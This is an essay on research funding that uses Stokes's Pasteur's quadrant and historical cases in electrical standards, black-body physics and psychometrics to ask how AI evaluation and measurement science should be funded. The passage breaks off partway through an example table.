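# Pasteur's quadrant and the funding of AI evaluation science

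## Stokes's quadrants and the question they raise for AI evaluation

Pasteur's quadrant is a name for research in which scientists seek general understanding and also have a practical use in mind. The name comes from the political scientist Donald Stokes. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he disputed the idea that basic and applied research are separate activities with opposed goals, a belief at the core of American science policy since the Second World War.

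AI evaluation, the testing of AI models for what they can do and how they behave, turns Stokes's dispute into a spending decision. A funder with a fixed sum can pay for tests of current models. It can pay statisticians and mathematicians to work on the theory of measurement without testing a particular model. Or it can pay for work meant to yield both test results soon and knowledge that stays useful after the model is replaced. Whether this third option is better value than the others depends on how sciences of measurement get started, and people who study science funding disagree about that.

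### What a score of 80% leaves open

Applied testing evaluates particular AI systems to inform a decision about them. For example, if a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a company can compare that score with the score of last year's model, or with a limit it set in advance, and decide what to do.

It is harder to infer from the 80% how the model would do on other questions. In the most favorable case, the tester drew the 100 questions at random from a large, well-defined pool. The standard error is then √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so the model's success rate on the whole pool is probably between 72% and 88%. But if the questions come in 20 groups of five, each about one passage of text, and the model always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong, the tester has only 20 independent observations. The standard error rises to about 0.09, and the range widens to roughly 62%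 to 98%.

Many tests, though, use questions that somebody wrote, perhaps picking ones that earlier models failed, rather than a random sample. No formula can then predict from the score how well the model will answer users' future questions. Some of the test questions may have been in the model's training data. The 20 it missed may all be the hard ones, in which case it would score near zero on a harder test.

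Measurement science is general knowledge of what a test measures, how uncertain its result is, and how far that result extends to other tasks and conditions. It includes foundational results, which are concepts, theorems or methods of measurement that hold beyond the test that prompted them. The sampling formula is a small example. Testers use this knowledge whenever they report a score with an error margin. The argument is about who will add to it and who will fund that work.

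### Bush's two claims, and a committee's law

Vannevar Bush, an engineer, directed the wartime US Office of Scientific Research and Development. In late 1944 President Roosevelt asked him what the government should do for research in peacetime. Bush (1945) answered in *Science, the Endless Frontier* that the government should pay for basic research, chiefly in universities, and let the universities control how they did it.

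Bush's argument rested on two claims, which appear on the same page of the edition republished by the National Science Foundation (2023), the US agency that grew out of his proposal. The first is that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends", and the second is that it is "the pacemaker of technological progress". He connected them by describing basic research as building up a fund of capital that practical applications draw on. He thought it was statistically certain that some fraction of the work would prove highly useful, but impossible to predict which.

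In *Completing the Bush Model*, an essay that condenses the argument of his book, Stokes noticed that each claim had come to be represented by a simple picture. The first became a spectrum, with basic research at one end and applied research at the other. The second became the linear model, in which basic research comes first and others then turn it into applied research, development and products.

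These two claims usually come with a warning that applied research will drive out pure research if the two are mixed. Stokes credited the warning to Bush and compared it to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. The wording comes from a committee led by Isaiah Bowman, president of Johns Hopkins University, which described a "perverse law" under which "applied research invariably drives out pure". Bush appended the committee's report to his own. Backhouse and Maas report in *A Road Not Taken* that two historians of science and two economists, including Paul Samuelson, helped shape the committee's recommendations.

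The committee said that law holds when there is pressure for immediate results and nobody has set up deliberate policies to guard against it. It therefore predicted crowding out, the loss of general research when it shares staff or money with urgent applied work, only for mixtures without such policies. Stokes's paraphrase, in which mixing is "sure" to end badly, is harsher than the original.

The evidence behind the law was thin. Bush reported that research spending by industry and government, nearly all of it applied, rose from $140 million in 1930 to $309 million in 1940, while spending in colleges and universities rose from $20 million to $31 million. Applied research grew faster, but university research still grew by about half, which does not suggest that it was being driven out (the endowed research institutes did shrink, from $5.2 million to $4.5 million). The war gave the committee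 better evidence. It wrote that much of science's wartime success was unhealthy, because it was won by disrupting or displacing the pure science on which later applications would depend. The wartime situation resembles AI evaluation more than any peacetime budget does, because in both a small pool of specialists works to a deadline and someone has a priority claim on their time.

The same committee described a class of work that fits neither of Bush's claims, which it called "background research". This included making maps, determining physical constants and setting standards for hormones, drugs and X-ray therapy. The committee thought the goals and methods of such work were reasonably clear in advance, so a government laboratory like the Bureau of Standards could plan it, and that much of it arose as a by-product of applied research. Some of what AI evaluation lacks is of this kind, such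 as agreed rules for reporting error margins. The rest is not, because nobody can plan how to standardise a quantity like "reasoning ability" before someone has worked out what it is.

Congress rejected most of Bush's organisational plan. By the time it created the National Science Foundation in 1950, other agencies had taken over medical, nuclear and military research, which left the new agency with little but pure research in universities. Stokes thought Bush's ideas prospered even though his plan failed because they suited an agency with such a narrow job. The Foundation's second annual report, quoted in Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear*, described a "technological sequence" of basic research, applied research and development, in which each stage depends on the one before.

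### How Stokes folded the line

Stokes's counterexample was Louis Pasteur. Pasteur began with pure chemistry research on crystals, then turned to diseases of silkworms, anthrax in sheep and cattle, cholera in chickens, rabies in people, and the spoiling of milk, wine and vinegar. According to Stokes, all of his later studies were applied, and he founded microbiology while doing them.

A line from basic to applied research is the wrong shape because it has no single place for Pasteur, who cared completely about both goals. The middle of the line would represent someone half committed to each, so Pasteur would have to be placed at both ends.

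Stokes bent the line from basic to applied research at its midpoint, turning the basic half upwards through ninety degrees. The vertical axis shows how far the search for understanding drives a piece of research, and the horizontal axis shows how far considerations of use drive it. Pasteur is a single point, high on both. Stokes saw both axes as matters of degree, and cut each in two only because, as he put it, the whole world loves dichotomies.

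| | No use in view | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks general understanding** | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | Unnamed | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Niels Bohr had no immediate use in mind as he searched for a model of the atom, though Stokes added that Bohr's ideas remade the world. Thomas Edison represents the opposite temperament. Stokes said he never gave his staff five minutes to consider the deeper significance of what they found while developing commercial electric light. One night Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, observed an effect that now bears his name, wrote it in his notebook and went on. Stokes repeated a remark by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg that Edison might have shared a Nobel prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to think about the effect.

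Stokes did not name the lower left cell, for research that seeks neither understanding nor use, but he noted that it is not empty. If the two goals were opposite ends of a single line, research low on one would have to be high on the other, so the existence of research low on both shows that there are two dimensions. AI evaluation has plausible examples, such as running a new model through an old benchmark because the announcement has a column for it, when no decision depends on the score and nobody learns what the benchmark measures.

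Theory can be use-inspired, so it does not always belong in Bohr's quadrant. In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez (2023) uses Stokes's scheme to sort work in his own branch of economics, the design of auctions and matching systems. He puts Nash implementation, a body of abstract theory, under Bohr, and the redesign of the system that matches American doctors to hospitals under Edison. He puts the Vickrey auction and the revenue equivalence theorem under Pasteur. Theory funded from a separate budget, with no duty to test particular systems, may therefore still belong in Pasteur's quadrant, because Stokes classifies research by its aims and does not specify which organisation should hold the money.

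Stokes replaced the pipeline with a picture of scientific understanding and technological know-how as two loosely coupled trajectories. Each often advances without the other, understanding through pure science and know-how through design and tinkering. But each sometimes strongly influences the other, often through use-inspired basic research. His best example is Irving Langmuir, who became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components made by General Electric, which no scientist had seen before industry produced them. Langmuir won a Nobel prize for working out their physics, and the company got patents that secured its market for years. AI models are also manufactured objects whose behaviour nobody could have studied before someone built them, so the parallel is fair, at least as to where the puzzles come from.

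None of this is an argument against pure research. Stokes ended his essay by saying that he did not reject Bush wholesale, and one of his two trajectories rises partly through pure science. He also didn't think that applied work reliably yields science, since one of his quadrants is for applied work that doesn't. He asked for institutional arrangements that would bring together judgements of social need and scientific promise. Whether the people who run the tests should also develop the theory is a separate question.

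### Objections

The quadrants sort research by motive, which a funder cannot see. Shaw (2022), in *Revisiting the Basic/Applied Science Distinction*, points out that grant reviewers judge the research itself and don't care whether applicants think of it as basic. The labels also change with time, Shaw adds. Max Planck's study of radiation was basic in 1902, but by the end of the century it supplied parameters for climate models. Technicians in the Second World War worked on the purely practical problem of reading radar images and messages through noise, and later reflection on that work produced detection theory, which became influential in psychology.

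The best reply comes from *The False Dichotomy*, an essay on the American research budget in Issues in Science and Technology, which proposes separating the reason for spending public money from the conditions under which researchers work. A funder knows its own reasons and can write down the conditions, including how long the money lasts, who picks the problems and what counts as success. Bush gave a test of this sort, based on the terms of a contract, which anyone can check. He wrote that research "ceases to be basic if immediate results are expected on short-term support", a line that the foreword to the Bush anniversary edition picks out.

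Military funding shows how much the conditions attached to research money matter. Stokes relates that a *Fortune* reporter at a 1948 meeting of the American Physical Society found that the Office of Naval Research had supported 80% of the papers. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred defence research money from any project without a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. The agencies then made academic applicants document that relationship, and most had no idea what to write. The military was the funder in both cases, but who had to justify the work, and how closely, had changed.

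Shaw proposes keeping the terms "basic" and "applied" only for urgent science, because forecasts of what research will be good for fail over decades but are often reasonable over a few years. AI testing seems to qualify, since a reviewer can usually tell whether a proposal will inform the next release decision, even if she has no idea whether it will matter in twenty years.

A second, stronger complaint is that Stokes chose his examples, Pasteur, Langmuir, Kelvin and Keynes, after they had succeeded. He left out the laboratories that hoped to get general science out of practical work and got none. Shaw makes this complaint about both the linear model and its reverse, in which basic science emerges from applied, because each rests on a small group of cases. In Stokes's defence, he was answering the claim that the two aims inherently conflict, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute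 that. He even included a miss, in Edison's notebook. But a funder wants to know how often such projects succeed, and a collection of famous successes cannot show that. Studies of grants, papers and patents might. Cases can show the steps by which a practical problem led to a general result, or failed to.

Some historians doubt that anyone held the linear model Stokes argued against. Edgerton writes in *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons* that no academic would want to be seen advocating it. Rosenberg declared in 1991, six years before Stokes's book, that everyone knew the model was dead (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022). According to Ballandonne's *The Old Economics of Science and the Nonlinear Model of Innovation* (2018), economists of science in the 1950s and 1960s neither developed nor supported it. *The Linear Model of Innovation*, a history of the idea,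 calls its precise source "nebulous". Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo argue in *In defence of the linear model* (2010) that many of the attacks rest on loose readings of it. Even Bush doesn't fit the model neatly, since he wrote that applied research in government and industry "must be vigorous" and proposed a foundation with divisions for medical and military goals.

All this is fair to the scholars but rather generous to the agencies. The Foundation's "technological sequence" is no straw man. Edgerton holds that the model is embedded in our histories, whatever academics say about it. The belief that pure science brings practical benefits later is also much older than Bush, and Kaldewey and Schauz report that it was already in place in Britain in the 1830s. Stokes's own evidence was the American response to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. The United States could have just built bigger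 rockets, but budgets rose sharply for almost every branch of science. Edgerton is also closer to Stokes on the substance than the objection suggests. Edgerton (2008) writes that industrial firms pioneered the scientific study of photography, metallurgy and the semiconductor, and that universities followed.

The historical dispute matters less to a funder of AI evaluation than it seems. A funder can reject the linear model entirely and still think that theory needs its own budget, because the claim that applied work crowds out theory is about how people spend their time under a deadline. That claim could be true even if every good idea in measurement began with a practical problem.

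### Two expectations and four questions

On one view, measurement science will grow out of testing. Testers are the first to encounter the puzzles, such as a score that changes when someone rewords the prompt, or two benchmarks for the same skill that rank models in opposite orders. A theorist without access to the models and the failed tests would miss most of these puzzles and could not tell which matter. On this view, the funder should fund measurement research inside organisations whose main job is testing.

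The opposite view is that funders should pay for theory separately and not interfere with it. A tester has to report on one model by a deadline, and by then the next model has arrived with its own deadline. Testers will therefore nearly always patch a broken test instead of finding out why it broke. On this view, the general ideas will come from people who can't be pulled away to finish a report.

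The history of radar can be used to support both views. Detection theory followed the practical problem of noisy signals, which fits the first view. But Bush noted that many of the leaders of radar development had spent the years before the war exploring the nucleus of the atom. And by Shaw's dating, the theory arrived about twenty years after the problem, which had long since stopped being urgent. Learning anything from such a case requires asking four questions about it.

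1. **What prompted the work?** For radar it was a practical need. Taken alone, this question favours Stokes, because almost any result has a practical problem somewhere in its past.
2. **Who paid, and on what terms?** The wartime government paid for radar. Shaw does not say who paid for the later reflection that produced the theory, and that is the payment a funder of measurement science would most like to know about.
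3. **What earlier theory did it use?** If testers only applied mathematics that someone else had developed for other reasons, the case supports separate funding even though the breakthrough happened in a testing laboratory.
4. **Did the result hold more widely?** Detection theory did, since psychologists with no interest in radar took it up. A clever repair to a single benchmark may be worth every penny to the people who rely on that benchmark, but it counts as measurement science only if it works on other tests.

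## Telegraph cables, lamp testing and the physics of measurement

In the 1850s British companies were buying thousands of miles of copper wire for undersea telegraph cables, with no agreed way to state how well the wire conducted. In the 1890s German lamp makers were competing on brightness without a dependable unit for it. Physicists' work on these problems contributed to two major results in physics, Maxwell's theory of light and Planck's radiation law. In both cases the physicists also relied on theory that no industry had asked for, so the cases support the view that measurement science grows out of testing less strongly than they seem to.

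### The Atlantic cable of 1858

The Atlantic Telegraph Company, registered in October 1856, promised its investors a working cable between Ireland and Newfoundland by the following summer. The historian Bruce Hunt writes in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* (2020) that a committee of three, none of them a cable engineer, settled on a design in ten days. In their report, they neither mentioned the electrical qualities of the copper or insulation nor asked for electrical tests. Wildman Whitehouse, the former surgeon who ran the company's electrical department, later said he had asked for three months to test samples, but Cyrus Field, the main promoter, replied "Pooh, nonsense".

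In early 1857 one of the directors, the Glasgow physicist William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin), measured wire from several suppliers. The best conducted nearly twice as well as the worst, although he and almost everyone else had assumed that all reasonably pure copper conducted about equally well. In July the board allowed him up to £15 to test more samples, but by then the manufacturers had finished all 2,500 miles of the cable. The company lost part of it in a failed attempt that August and ordered 900 miles more. Thomson persuaded the board to require good conductivity, and according to Hunt this was the first contract to specify a cable's electrical qualities. The supplier raised its price only from £40 to £42 a mile, and Whitehouse reported that the new conductor was 28% to 30% better than the average unselected wire.

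Whitehouse was also a keen measurer, but he used an instrument of his own design. A pulse of current magnetised an iron core, which pulled on a lever, and the heaviest weight the lever could lift, in grains, was the pulse's "value". J. N. Hearder, an electrician in Plymouth, objected that the pull of such a core is not proportional to the current, so a ten-grain pulse might not be twice as strong as a five-grain one. Each reading also combined the effects of resistance, induction and leaking insulation, which Whitehouse had no ready way to separate. He offered to set aside one perfect specimen of the instrument as a standard for other electricians to adjust theirs to, but nobody accepted.

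Ships landed the cable on 5 August 1858, and within a month it had effectively stopped working. Locating the fault required units of resistance. Suppose a 2,000-mile cable has a leak ten miles from Ireland, and the leak has the same resistance as ten miles of cable. Half the current arriving from Newfoundland reaches Ireland, because the leak and the last ten miles of cable resist it equally. Only about 1/200 of the current sent from Ireland reaches Newfoundland, because the leak has far less resistance than the 2,000 miles of cable. Weak signals at the Newfoundland end therefore meant that the leak was nearer Ireland. To find out how near, an electrician had to compare resistances, and Whitehouse had no standard coils for this. He guessed that the leak was in the harbour and had a crew cut out and replace cable there, against the board's orders. Thomson and another engineer, Cromwell Varley,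 later measured the resistance carefully and placed the fault hundreds of miles out, in water too deep for repairs.

Hot sun had melted insulation in the yard before the first voyage, and Whitehouse probably made the damage worse by sending pulses of thousands of volts into the already faulty line, so the cable's failure can't be blamed on bad units alone. Good standards would still have let the company reject poor copper in the factory, and would have spared it a futile repair.

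### The committee and its spinning coil

A government-funded inquiry followed, which Hunt's *To Rule the Waves* credits with giving an important push to the search for reliable electrical standards. IEEE's *Standardisation of the OHM* records that two cable engineers, Latimer Clark and Charles Bright, proposed such standards in an 1861 paper to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The Association set up a committee the same year on the initiative of Thomson and another cable engineer, Fleeming Jenkin.

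The committee could have defined the unit as the resistance of a particular object. Grant and Thompson report in *Standardization of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867* that the committee considered many wire standards and a column of mercury proposed by Werner Siemens, the Berlin telegraph manufacturer. But Thomson wanted an absolute unit, defined through length, mass and time. Absolute units let a physicist calculate the energy a wire gives off as heat directly from its current and resistance, without a separately measured conversion factor.

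In 1863 the physicists James Clerk Maxwell and Balfour Stewart, together with Jenkin, measured a resistance in this way by spinning a coil of wire about a vertical axis. As the coil turns, the Earth's magnetic field drives a current through it, and the lower the coil's resistance, the larger the current. The current produces a magnetic field of its own, which pushes a small magnet hanging at the centre of the coil away from north. If the coil has *n* turns of radius *a* and spins at angular speed ω, and the magnet settles at an angle θ from north, then

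R = π²n²aω / tan θ

apart from some corrections, such as one for the coil's effect on its own current. The strength of the Earth's field does not appear in the formula. A stronger field would drive more current, but it would also hold the magnet more firmly to the north, and these effects cancel. The experimenters were left with a number of turns, an angle, a length and a speed of rotation. A length divided by a time is a velocity, so in this system resistance comes out in metres per second, odd as that sounds.

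The committee set its unit, later called the ohm, at ten million metres per second, a size that Grant and Thompson say suited telegraph engineers. It then sent standard coils around the world. According to Hunt's *Units and Standards* (2020), manufacturers came to aim for a cable that was in effect a chain of standard ohms laid end to end, with the properties of each section recorded.

The committee's coils were more reliable than the absolute value assigned to them. The American physicist Henry Rowland, in *Research on the Absolute Unit of Electrical Resistance*, noted that a German and a Danish remeasurement each differed from that value by 2%, in opposite directions. The unit eventually proved a little over 1% too small. This hardly mattered for finding faults, because an engineer compares the damaged line with a mile of sound cable, and any error in the unit cancels out. The cable industry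 needed coils that agreed with one another, and Siemens's mercury standard might have served it nearly as well, but physicists wanted a unit tied to length and time.

### Weber's units and Maxwell's theory of light

That physics was about a decade old and built on earlier work. In the early 1830s Carl Friedrich Gauss, at Göttingen, worked out how to express the strength of the Earth's magnetism in units of length, mass and time, so that observers in different places could compare their readings. His colleague Wilhelm Weber extended the method to electric currents and, by 1851, to resistance. The two men strung a telegraph wire across the town in 1833 for their own use, but no telegraph company had asked them for units.

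In 1851 Thomson extended Weber's system to energy, and he sent Weber a piece of wire so that Weber could determine its resistance. Weber did not return it until 1855, and from then on Thomson used it to link his own measurements together. In his *Note on the Contributions of Fleeming Jenkin*, Thomson credited Jenkin with being the first to bring systematically into practice "the grand system of absolute measurement founded in Germany by Gauss and ...". By Thomson's account, Germany adopted the system 22 years after England did. Cable engineers were therefore the first large group to use absolute measurement.

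Maxwell's interest in the committee began with light. Physicists had two ways to define a unit of electric charge, one based on the force between charges at rest and the other on the force between currents. The ratio of the two units is a velocity. Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch measured this ratio in the mid-1850s by working out the charge on a condenser (a device for storing charge) from its electrostatic effects, then discharging the condenser through a galvanometer, which responds to current. They got about 311 million metres per second. In 1861 Maxwell built a mechanical model of the medium that he thought carried electric and magnetic forces, and found that waves in it should travel at a speed exactly equal to this ratio. Measurements of the speed of light at the time ranged from about 298 to 315 million metres per second, and he concluded that light was such a wave.

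Maxwell had the theory before he joined the committee in 1862. Hunt (2020), in *The Ohm, the Speed of Light, and Maxwell's Theory*, says that he joined to look for evidence for it. Hunt argues that the committee gave him the habit of stating the theory in quantities he could measure, which is why his 1864 paper, *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field*, relied on the ratio of units and no longer on a hypothetical mechanism. Yet as the source for the velocity, Maxwell cited "experiments such as those of Weber".

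Maxwell then measured the ratio himself. *On a Method of Making a Direct Comparison* (Maxwell, 1868) describes how he balanced the attraction between two charged discs against the repulsion between two coils carrying current. Willoughby Smith, a cable engineer, lent him the resistances he needed, of over a million ohms, and Jenkin and his partner lent the galvanometer. Before calculating any results, Maxwell discarded five readings because someone had touched the apparatus. The other twelve averaged 28.8 ohms, or 288 million metres per second.

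Maxwell estimated the probable error at about a sixth of one per cent from the scatter of his readings. The modern value for the speed of light is 299.8 million metres per second, so his result was about 4% too low, and Weber and Kohlrausch's had been about 4% too high. A decade of work on standards, driven by telegraph cables, had not brought physicists closer to the true value of this ratio, but it did give them a second value, from a different method, that was still near the speed of light. Hunt says that Maxwell's measurement of the ratio was for a long time some of the best experimental evidence for his theory.

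Hunt also makes a bigger claim, that the British "did field theory because they had submarine cables". Pulses on undersea cables arrived late and smeared out, because the current had to charge the insulation around the wire as it went. Engineers on overhead lines rarely met this effect, but on a long cable it could ruin the business, so British physicists had a commercial reason to think about what happens in the space around a wire. This is a good explanation of why field theory found an audience in Britain, but a weaker one of where the theory came from, since Michael Faraday put forward the central ideas in the 1830s, before there were any submarine cables. Hunt also compares Britain with only Germany, France and the United States, and the four countries differed in much besides cables.

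The funding was as mixed as the ideas. The company was reluctant to pay for research. It spent about £13,000 on Whitehouse's department, but when Thomson asked for £2,000 to finish his mirror galvanometer, the instrument actually used to read the transatlantic signals, the board first refused and later gave him £500. He paid the rest himself. The British Association supported the standards committee, which had eight years to do its work and did not have to pass or fail anyone's cable. Weber had done his work as a university professor.

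One piece of general science came directly from a factory. At the Birkenhead cable works in 1859 and 1860, Jenkin measured how much the insulation increased a wire's capacity to hold charge. Thomson called this the first true measurement of that property since Faraday discovered it, made when most authorities ignored or denied its existence. Jenkin promised a full account in the second part of a paper, which never appeared.

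### Siemens's institute in Berlin

Werner Siemens, the manufacturer whose mercury column the committee had passed over, spent part of the 1880s pressing for a state physics laboratory in Berlin. He argued that no country's industry could gain and keep a leading position unless the country also led in science, which is close to the second claim Bush made some sixty years later. He thought university professors had too much teaching and too little equipment for long programmes of exact measurement. He offered the state land for a site, and in 1887 the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt (the Imperial Institute of Physics and Technology) was established, with the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz as its designated head. The European Physical Society describes it as the first metrology institute in the world.

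The institute had a scientific section, which took on research that needed more time or better equipment than a university could offer, and a technical section, which tested and certified instruments for industry. Henry Carhart spent the last months of 1899 there as a guest. His account for American electrical engineers, *The Imperial Physico-Technical Institution in Charlottenburg* (1900), listed the institute's business as physical research, the supply of standards and the verification of instruments.

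One standard that industry wanted was for brightness. Gas and electric companies were competing for the same customers, who could not compare their lamps without a common unit. Germany used the Hefner lamp, which an engineer at Siemens's firm had designed. It burned amyl acetate with a flame 40 millimetres high, but the flame's brightness varied with the humidity and pressure of the air. A better standard would be a hot object whose light depended only on its temperature.

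Physicists already knew that such an object would be a black body, one that absorbs all the radiation that reaches it. Around 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff had reasoned from the second law of thermodynamics that a body in thermal equilibrium emits radiation at each wavelength as well as it absorbs it. A black body is therefore the strongest possible emitter at its temperature, and its spectrum is the same whatever it is made of. Jörg Hollandt's essay *The Black Body and the Quantization of the World* (2025) says that finding a formula for this spectrum became "the most prominent challenge of theoretical physics" towards the end of the century.

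No real surface is perfectly black. In 1895 Wilhelm Wien and Otto Lummer, both at the institute, proposed using a hollow container with a small hole, kept at an even temperature. Light that enters the hole bounces around until the walls have absorbed nearly all of it, so the hole behaves as a black surface, and the radiation leaving it is very close to Kirchhoff's ideal. Lummer and his colleagues spent the next few years building such cavities, heating them to well over a thousand degrees and measuring the radiation.

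### From the cavity to Planck's law

In 1896 Wien published a formula for the spectrum. At frequency ν and absolute temperature T, it made the intensity proportional to ν³e^(−bν/T), where *b* is a constant. It fitted well at short wavelengths, but by 1900 Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim were finding too much radiation at longer ones. That autumn Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum measured much further into the infrared, and found the intensity rising almost in proportion to the temperature. Rubens told Max Planck, a theorist at the University of Berlin, and within days Planck had a new formula:

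intensity ∝ ν³ / (e^(bν/T) − 1)

Planck's formula differs from Wien's only by the −1 in the denominator. At high frequencies the exponential is so large that subtracting one makes almost no difference, and the two formulas agree. At low frequencies the exponential is only slightly bigger than one, so the denominator shrinks to about bν/T and the intensity becomes nearly proportional to temperature. At 51 micrometres, a wavelength that Rubens and Kurlbaum used, Wien's formula predicts about 20% more radiation when the cavity goes from 750 to 1,500 kelvin, while Planck's predicts about 120% more, a difference too large to miss.

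Planck presented the formula in October 1900. In December he derived it by treating energy as coming in discrete amounts, which was the first step towards quantum theory. EPS says the institute's measurements led him to this step.

It is less clear how much credit the lamp trade deserves. Cahan (1989), in *An Institute for an Empire*, the main scholarly history of the institute, treats it as a place that united people from physics, technology, industry and the state. The need for a light standard helps explain why the institute was building cavities and sensitive detectors, but not why it made the measurements that mattered most. For green light from a body at 2,000 kelvin, roughly the temperature of an early carbon filament, Wien's and Planck's formulas differ by about one part in a million, so someone who only wanted to standardise lamps had no reason to replace Wien's law. An engineer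 might also care about the infrared, where a lamp wastes most of its energy. But Rubens and Kurlbaum were testing a theory when they measured at 51 micrometres, and only about 0.03% of the radiation from a body at 1,500 kelvin lies at that wavelength or beyond.

The lighting industry did not get its standard until 1948, when an international body defined the unit of brightness using a black body held at the freezing point of platinum. By then Planck's law was used in fields from astronomy to the measurement of furnace temperatures, and its constant appeared throughout atomic physics.

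The German state paid for the cavities through an institute with a standing budget, and it let some of the staff follow a question for years. It also paid Planck, as a professor whose job did not involve lamps. He had come to black-body radiation in the 1890s to understand the second law of thermodynamics. Siemens's institute gave him data that a university laboratory was unlikely to have produced, and his university post left him free to spend years working out what the data meant.

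### Testing and research after 1900

Siemens had hoped that a separate scientific section would protect research from the demand for certificates. That demand grew with German industry, and testing took up more of the institute's work in the new century. The group behind the radiation measurements also broke up, but testing may not have been the cause. Wien left for a university post in 1896, before the best results, and Lummer left for one in 1904. Good physicists in Germany wanted university chairs, and might have left even a laboratory that did no testing.

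In 1914 the institute's president, Emil Warburg, ended the separation between the sections by regrouping the laboratories by subject, which put research and testing in the same field under one head. Research continued, and in 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld discovered there that superconductors expel magnetic fields, a result unrelated to the institute's certification work. The research section was separate when the radiation work was done, but the later record does not show that good research depended on this separation.

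For AI evaluation, the two cases show that urgent testing can combine with older, independent theory to produce general science, but they don't show how often this happens.

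## Mental tests and the theory of measurement

Psychologists developed two theories of mental measurement in the twentieth century. Item response theory, a family of models that predict success on a question from the taker's ability and the question's difficulty, grew out of the work of organisations with large numbers of tests to score. The axiomatic theory of measurement came from academics who wanted to know when numbers can represent an attribute at all, a question of no immediate use to testing programmes. Large exam programmes now depend on item response theory, and few testers use the axioms. But the axioms showed how to check whether numbers can represent the attribute being tested, which mental testers had assumed since before the First World War and testers of AI systems now assume too.

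### School tests and army tests

In 1904 the French education ministry set up a commission on children who could not keep up with ordinary lessons. One member, the psychologist Alfred Binet, wanted a way to identify them that did not depend on teachers' impressions. The next year he and a doctor, Théodore Simon, published 30 tasks in order of difficulty, from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining how two abstract words differ. Binet wrote that the scale ranked children rather than measuring their intelligence as one measures length, but that the ranking was enough for practical purposes.

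The US Army needed tests more urgently, and in 1917 a group of psychologists under Robert Yerkes wrote them within weeks. By early 1919 about 1.7 million recruits had taken them. Men who could read English took a test called Alpha, and the others took Beta, which relied on pictures. The tests gave the Army a fast way to sort men but produced hardly any measurement theory. In 1923 Carl Brigham, who had worked on the tests, used a scale that combined Alpha and Beta scores to rank nationalities by intelligence. He withdrew the ranking in 1930, partly because he no longer thought it legitimate to combine scores from such different tests.

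Brigham's mistake was an extreme case of a problem that every large testing programme has. A college has to compare candidates who sat different versions of an exam on different dates, and one version is always a little harder. A candidate's percentage correct therefore depends on both their ability and the difficulty of the version they sat.

Frederic Lord worked on this at the Educational Testing Service, which American education bodies had founded in 1947 to run such exams. His job was an early example of embedded measurement research, which is done inside an organisation whose main work is testing. In 1952 he published a theory that treated ability as separate from the score. The statistician Allan Birnbaum gave it a more convenient mathematical form later in the decade, in reports for the US Air Force. In Denmark, the social affairs ministry wanted to know whether remedial teaching had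 helped poor readers. The statistician Georg Rasch found that the children had read different texts at different ages, so he developed a similar theory to compare them. He then applied it to an intelligence test for Danish army recruits.

### Comparing people who took different questions

Birnbaum's version is the two-parameter model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a particular person answers a particular question correctly. The person's ability is θ, and the question's difficulty is b, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the exponent is zero and the person has an even chance. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success depends on ability. If a question has b = 1 and a = 1.5, someone with an ability of 2 has an 82% chance of getting it right, someone at 1 has 50%, and someone at 0 has 18%. If a were only 0.5, those chances would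 be 62%, 50% and 38%, and the examiner would learn much less about ability from the answer.

Now suppose that Anna gets 50 of 100 hard questions right, all with b = 1, and Ben gets 70 of 100 easy ones, all with b = −1. Let a be 1 throughout. Solving the formula for ability gives

θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P)) / a

which puts Anna at 1 + 0 = 1 and Ben at −1 + 0.85 = −0.15. Anna is the more able, despite her lower score. The model also predicts that Ben would have got about 24 of Anna's questions right, and an examiner could check this by giving them to him.

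Only the difference θ − b appears in the formula, so adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. If Anna's version and Ben's had no questions in common, and nobody like Anna had ever taken Ben's, the examiner could add any number to all the abilities and difficulties for one version without contradicting any data. Exam programmes therefore put some of the same questions into several versions, or give several versions to similar groups.

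Rasch's model is the special case in which every question has the same a. With a = 1, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of P / (1 − P)) are θ − b. Subtracting one person's log-odds from another's on the same question cancels b and leaves the difference between their abilities. Any set of questions that fits the model should therefore give the same comparison, apart from chance.

This result is foundational. It came from practical testing, and test programmes and government bodies paid for most of the work. It has since spread to attitude surveys, medical questionnaires and AI. Government institutes have applied it to AI safety tests, and the evaluation organisation METR fits a similar curve using task length in place of difficulty. The result also drew on academic science. Since the nineteenth century, experimenters had been plotting how often a person notices a difference between two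 weights or two lights, and had found an S-shaped curve. In 1925 L. L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, used the same curve for children's test questions.

### When numbers may represent an attribute

Those experiments began with Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 published a programme for measuring sensations. Michell (2020), a historian and critic of psychological measurement, names Fechner's work as one of two movements that stimulated interest in the logic of measurement. The other was an effort by mathematicians to establish their subject as an independent discipline, and neither movement was producing results for a customer.

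Psychology's main obstacle was that nobody can combine two people's intelligence the way a physicist can lay two rods end to end and check that their lengths add up. The physicist Norman Campbell argued that fundamental measurement required such an operation. In 1932 the British Association, which had standardised the ohm in the 1860s, set up a committee that included Campbell to decide whether anyone could measure sensations. After eight years its members still disagreed. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens avoided this requirement by defining measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rule, a definition that almost any scoring scheme meets.

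Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, and John Tukey, a statistician, found a better answer in 1964. They showed that a researcher can sometimes establish that an attribute is a quantity from nothing more than the order of some results. Suppose that three groups of pupils answer three questions, with these success rates:

| | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
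| **Weak group** | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| **Middle group** | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| **Strong group** | 80% | 75% | 50% |

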